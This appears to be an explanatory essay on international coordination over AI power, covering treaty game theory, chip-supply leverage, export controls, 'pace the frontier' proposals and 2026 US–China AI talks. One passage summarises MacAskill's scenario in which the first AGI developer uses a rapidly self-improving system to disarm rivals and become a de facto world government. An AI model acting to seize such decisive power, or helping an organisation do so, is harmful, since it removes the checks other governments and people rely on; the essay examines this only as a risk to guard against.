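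### A game between two countries

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to keep limits that disperse power but slow growth. The numbers show how much each government values each outcome.

| | B keeps its limits | B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its limits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A drops them | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more by dropping its limits, and the same is true of B. So both drop them and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI companies, whose leaders increasingly think progress may have to slow but can't risk slowing down alone.

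Inspections can make it worthwhile to keep the limits. Suppose A secretly drops its limits, and B has a chance v of finding out in time to drop its own. A's expected payoff from cheating is v × 1 + (1 − v) × 4. If v is at least 1/3, this is no more than the 3 that A gets when both countries keep their limits, so inspections could deter cheating even if they missed up to two-thirds of violations. But if successful cheating brought a permanent lead worth 20, inspectors would have to catch about 89% of violations. The global minimum tax deters cheating differently, by letting other governments collect the tax that a haven doesn't.

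Repeated dealing also helps, because B can retaliate in later years. A has no reason to cheat if

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

where T is the yearly payoff from undetected cheating, R the payoff when both keep their limits and P the payoff when neither does. δ is the value a government puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's, and k is the number of years before B finds out. In the example, the right-hand side is 1/3. A government with a δ of 0.9 won't cheat if it expects B to find out within ten years. With a δ of 0.7, B has to find out within three.

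The formula assumes that B can still retaliate when it finds out that A has cheated. If A's economy had grown to ten times the size of B's by then, retaliation might hardly matter. The faster AI makes economies grow, the sooner inspectors have to detect cheating.

The game also assumes that both governments prefer mutual limits to none. An autocrat who expects to run a centralised economy has no reason to sign a treaty that strengthens his courts. But democracies only need to stop his system from gaining a decisive advantage, and an agreement could do that by limiting both sides' AI chips or military robots, even if he shares no power at home. Foreign inspectors can count chips and robots more easily than they can judge whether a country's courts still restrain its government.

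Governments should find it easier to agree on safety than on preventing centralisation, because whoever ends up in control gains from centralisation. If a race could end in disaster for everyone, A might get only 2 if it alone dropped its limits, less than the 3 it gets when both countries keep them. Neither country would then want to cheat, though each would still need reassurance that the other would keep its limits.

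### How much do democracies produce?

A rough addition of IMF forecasts for 2026 gives the democracies on V-Dem's list about 63% of world output at market exchange rates.

| | Approximate share of world output |
|---|---|
| United States | 25.5% |
| European Union without Hungary | 18% |
| Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia and South Korea | 12% |
| Other democracies | 8% |
| All democracies | 63% |
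| All except the United States | 38% |

Reclassifying borderline cases such as Indonesia and Mexico could change the democracies' share of world output by about three percentage points. V-Dem classes India as an autocracy, and counting it as a democracy would add another three or so. Measured at purchasing power parity, the democracies produce only about half of world output, or about a third without the United States.

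By the market measure, then, a united group of democracies would have the majority that Davidson thinks a bloc needs to outgrow everyone else. Without the United States, the others would fall well short of it, although their combined economy would still be about half as large again as America's. The American government is not a reliable partner in such a project. Trump said in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.)

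An alliance can reward members for keeping their safeguards. In December 2022 the EU froze €6.3 billion of funding for Hungary over concerns about corruption and the rule of law. A year later it released about €10 billion that it had withheld separately, after Hungary strengthened the independence of its judges. The pressure produced some legal changes, but V-Dem still classed Hungary as an autocracy at the end of 2025. The EU could apply this pressure only because Hungary's economy was much smaller than the rest of the bloc's combined, so nobody could do the same to the United States.

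### Countries that control essential supplies

A country with a small economy can still have a lot of leverage if others depend on what it makes. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on advanced chip-printing machines. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and a Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all of the chips. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note by MacAskill, suggests that other countries could threaten to withhold such products until the leading country gave them access to its AI.

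China showed in 2025 that this kind of threat can work against the world's largest economy. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers use in magnets, motors and weapons. In October it announced sweeping controls on exporting them. Within weeks the two countries reached a deal in which China suspended the new controls for a year and the United States cut tariffs and suspended some of its own export restrictions.

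The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan are less free to make such threats. ASML buys essential parts from the United States, and the Dutch government has never let it sell its most advanced machines to China, largely because of American pressure. South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military support. Any one of the three countries could disrupt chip production by itself, but they would need each other's help to withstand American retaliation.

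The leverage would also take time to work, because machines and chips that customers already own keep running. If a leader's computing capacity were doubling every year and a boycott stopped all growth, after one year the leader would have half the capacity it had expected, and after three years an eighth. That would be very serious in a close race, but it would also give the leader a strong reason to build its own supply chain. Chinese engineers had reportedly built a prototype of ASML's most advanced kind of machine by 2025, though it hadn't produced working chips. If AI shortened such projects from decades to a few years, the suppliers would lose their leverage much sooner.

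### Countries without a frontier AI company

Most countries have no leading AI developer and supply nothing essential to AI. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that these countries have more to fear from AI than American workers do, because American voters can press their government to tax AI companies or restrict automation, while a Portuguese voter has no such influence over a company in San Francisco. He assumes that AI progress continues, that American developers capture most of the gains and that power goes to whoever can use the best systems.

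Foreigners may not be able to buy those systems. Developers worry about rivals copying their models, criminals misusing them and computing power running short, which gives them reasons to serve trusted Americans first. Leicht points out that Anthropic first released its Mythos model, in April 2026, only to selected organisations in the United States, and that Washington objected when Anthropic wanted to add more organisations. By late May a few American companies had a two-month head start. He adds that the government later used its export-control powers in a dispute with Anthropic, and that this in effect cut off worldwide access to Claude Fable 5.

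How much a two-month delay matters depends on what the AI is used for. A hospital can manage with a slightly older model, but a bank defending itself against hackers needs AI at least as good as theirs. Leicht also doubts that other developers will stay only a few months behind, because they have less money for chips and Chinese companies seem to be publishing fewer of their models.

He warns countries against responding with protectionism. A government that makes its companies use inferior domestic AI raises their costs, so it also has to shield them from foreign competitors, and then shield the companies that buy from them. Each step makes reopening the economy more painful. South Korea and Taiwan prospered after protecting young industries, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world, which Europe isn't. People in an isolated country could still get richer, but they would have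 less and less that the leading countries wanted, and so less influence, which is close to Dai's prediction.

Leicht recommends getting access to American AI and using it well:

- Countries can offer sites, electricity or funding for American data centres in return for guaranteed access to the AI that runs there.
- Those with military bases or important exports can bargain with what they already have.
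- Governments can copy Denmark's "flexicurity", which lets companies dismiss workers easily but gives those workers generous temporary benefits and retraining.
- They can invest in work that AI makes more valuable, such as chip machinery in the Netherlands, precision manufacturing in Germany and Japan, or medicine production in India.

The advice on data centres is sensible for a single country, but countries that follow it separately will compete with each other. If ten of them have spare electricity and American companies need it from only three, the companies can choose the three that ask for least. Countries that agreed on minimum terms before negotiating would get better terms. Hosting gives a government some leverage because it can cut off the power, but a developer could delete its model remotely and leave the host with only the chips.

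Leicht accepts that his plan involves "deeply entrenched technological dependence" and some geopolitical submission. The plan could keep a country rich without giving it any say over how the leader uses AI. He dismisses attempts to catch up because middle-sized countries lack the talent and capital. That argument is convincing for France or Japan alone, but less so for all the democracies outside the United States, which together can afford a leading developer. They lack a shared government that can spend the money quickly and choose where to build.

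### Export controls and the power they create

A group of countries can try to hold rivals back instead of persuading them to slow down. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence in November 2026. The Commerce Department had just tightened the rules, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

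A lead in AI gives democracies time to be cautious. If they are a year ahead, they can develop AI at two-thirds of their rival's speed for three years before the rival catches up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, therefore wants any slowdown to be accompanied by restrictions on chips, chipmaking equipment and the copying of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These restrictions may not work for long. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200 chips because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

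Export controls can also centralise power among the countries that use them. Officials decide which companies and foreign governments can buy chips or use models, and they can use that power for other purposes. The Fable 5 dispute affected an American company and its customers in allied countries. Restrictions on Chinese developers weaken some of the cheapest competitors to American AI companies, which helps the American companies charge more. A country whose lead frees it from the pressure to cut corners also has much less reason to bargain.

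These are good reasons to limit the officials' discretion, for example with published criteria and appeals to a court, but they don't show that democracies should drop the controls. If China gained the lead, its government would make these decisions with even fewer checks.

### Proposals to slow AI down

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other leading developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They weren't asking for an immediate pause. Their main concern was that companies and countries all face pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to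 pace automated research*. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps in September:

- Each leading company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once.
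- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

The evaluators would provide the inspections that the two-country game requires, at least at companies that let them in. Amodei acknowledges that some agreements between companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law is one obstacle, since competitors who agree to delay better products resemble a cartel.

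*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation in November that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds its successors without human help. Of Amodei's proposals, this is the most relevant to preventing centralisation, although he offers it for safety. A speed limit would make it harder for a developer to turn a small lead into a huge one, but it wouldn't stop a company from buying its competitors or replacing most of the workforce. According to Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also opposes broad federal pre-emption, so American states could keep stricter rules of their own.

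Slowing everyone down might protect the present leaders, since followers can't overtake them if nobody may move quickly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to the industry policing itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. A law could reduce this problem by setting stricter limits for whoever is ahead.

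Neither the US nor China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, welcomed the idea. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump replied "whoever wins AI wins" and that China's state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back and preserve an American monopoly.

### The talks between the United States and China

Before 2026, the United States and China had made one limited agreement on AI, in November 2024, to keep it out of the command of nuclear weapons. At talks in Switzerland earlier that year, the Chinese delegation had dismissed American worries about runaway AI and complained about export controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Trump's administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Mythos's ability to break into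 computer systems alarmed both governments.

In September 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, established a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both governments. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Bessent said in November he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

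In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that before the channel could work, both countries would have to make their AI companies report serious incidents and agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship could support, because China still believes it can catch up.

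After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never start a major military operation without human involvement. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check or enforce the agreement. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), the two presidents were due to meet again within days, at the start of December, and their armed forces were in regular contact.

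The dialogue and the incident channel address only safety. The understanding on military AI is closer to a safeguard against centralisation, because a person who takes part in a decision can refuse. But one loyal general would satisfy it, and it doesn't cover police or soldiers who act against their own citizens. None of these measures limits how much of an economy or government a small group can control. They may still help governments agree on such limits later, since governments that already exchange incident reports have some practice in checking each other's claims.

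### Who would enforce a worldwide limit?

A body strong enough to stop any country from breaking an agreement would be more powerful than any government today, so it could create the extreme centralisation the agreement was meant to prevent.

MacAskill argues that such a body might emerge even if nobody planned it. The organisation that first built AGI would decide what the system should aim for. If the system then improved itself very quickly, the organisation might automate nearly all work, build an army, disarm other countries and block competing projects, which would in effect make it a world government. He thinks a private company is least likely to reach this position, because its own government could take it over first. He treats the scenario only as something worth preparing for, and says he holds his conclusions weakly.

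To prepare for it, he would prefer a project run by several democratic governments under a temporary agreement that they must renegotiate after a set number of years. Each government would have a fixed share of the votes. If votes depended on population, a country could gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens, and if every country had one vote, a hundred small countries could each have at least a hundred times as many votes per person as the United States. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible assurances that it would respect their independence.

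He leaves most countries out partly because the United States would never accept a global democracy. He also argues that the largest gain comes from replacing one ruler with representatives of hundreds of millions of people, because that step multiplies the number of people represented far more than extending membership to all 8 billion would. This is a reasonable way to measure the variety of values represented, but the other 7 billion or so people would have to rely on promises. Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that those promises would stop being credible once outsiders could no longer threaten the project.

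The members' voting rules would matter too. Suppose five members have 45, 20, 15, 10 and 10 votes. With a simple majority, the largest member needs only one partner, while the other four must all unite to defeat it. If changes to the AI's aims required 70 votes, the largest member would need at least two partners, but it could also veto any change alone. Voting rules would give little protection if one member held the data centres and could ignore a vote, so the members would also have to divide the hardware and the access codes.

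Another drawback of a broad coalition is that it would be harder for outsiders to restrain. MacAskill notes that they could restrain a single country by withholding chip components, but that a coalition might include the whole supply chain. Adding the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would disperse power inside the project but remove one of the few outside checks on it.

Governments could instead create inspectors with no enforcement power. The International Atomic Energy Agency works roughly this way: it can report that a country has broken nuclear rules, but other governments decide what to do about it. This arrangement disperses power, but it sometimes fails. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

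Enforcement might work better for AI if the suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines each promised to stop deliveries to any country that inspectors caught cheating. No single government would control enforcement, and a country that cheated would have to win over several governments to escape it. But the threat would work only against countries that still needed to import new chips or machines, so governments would have to agree on it before AI systems could design and build replacements.
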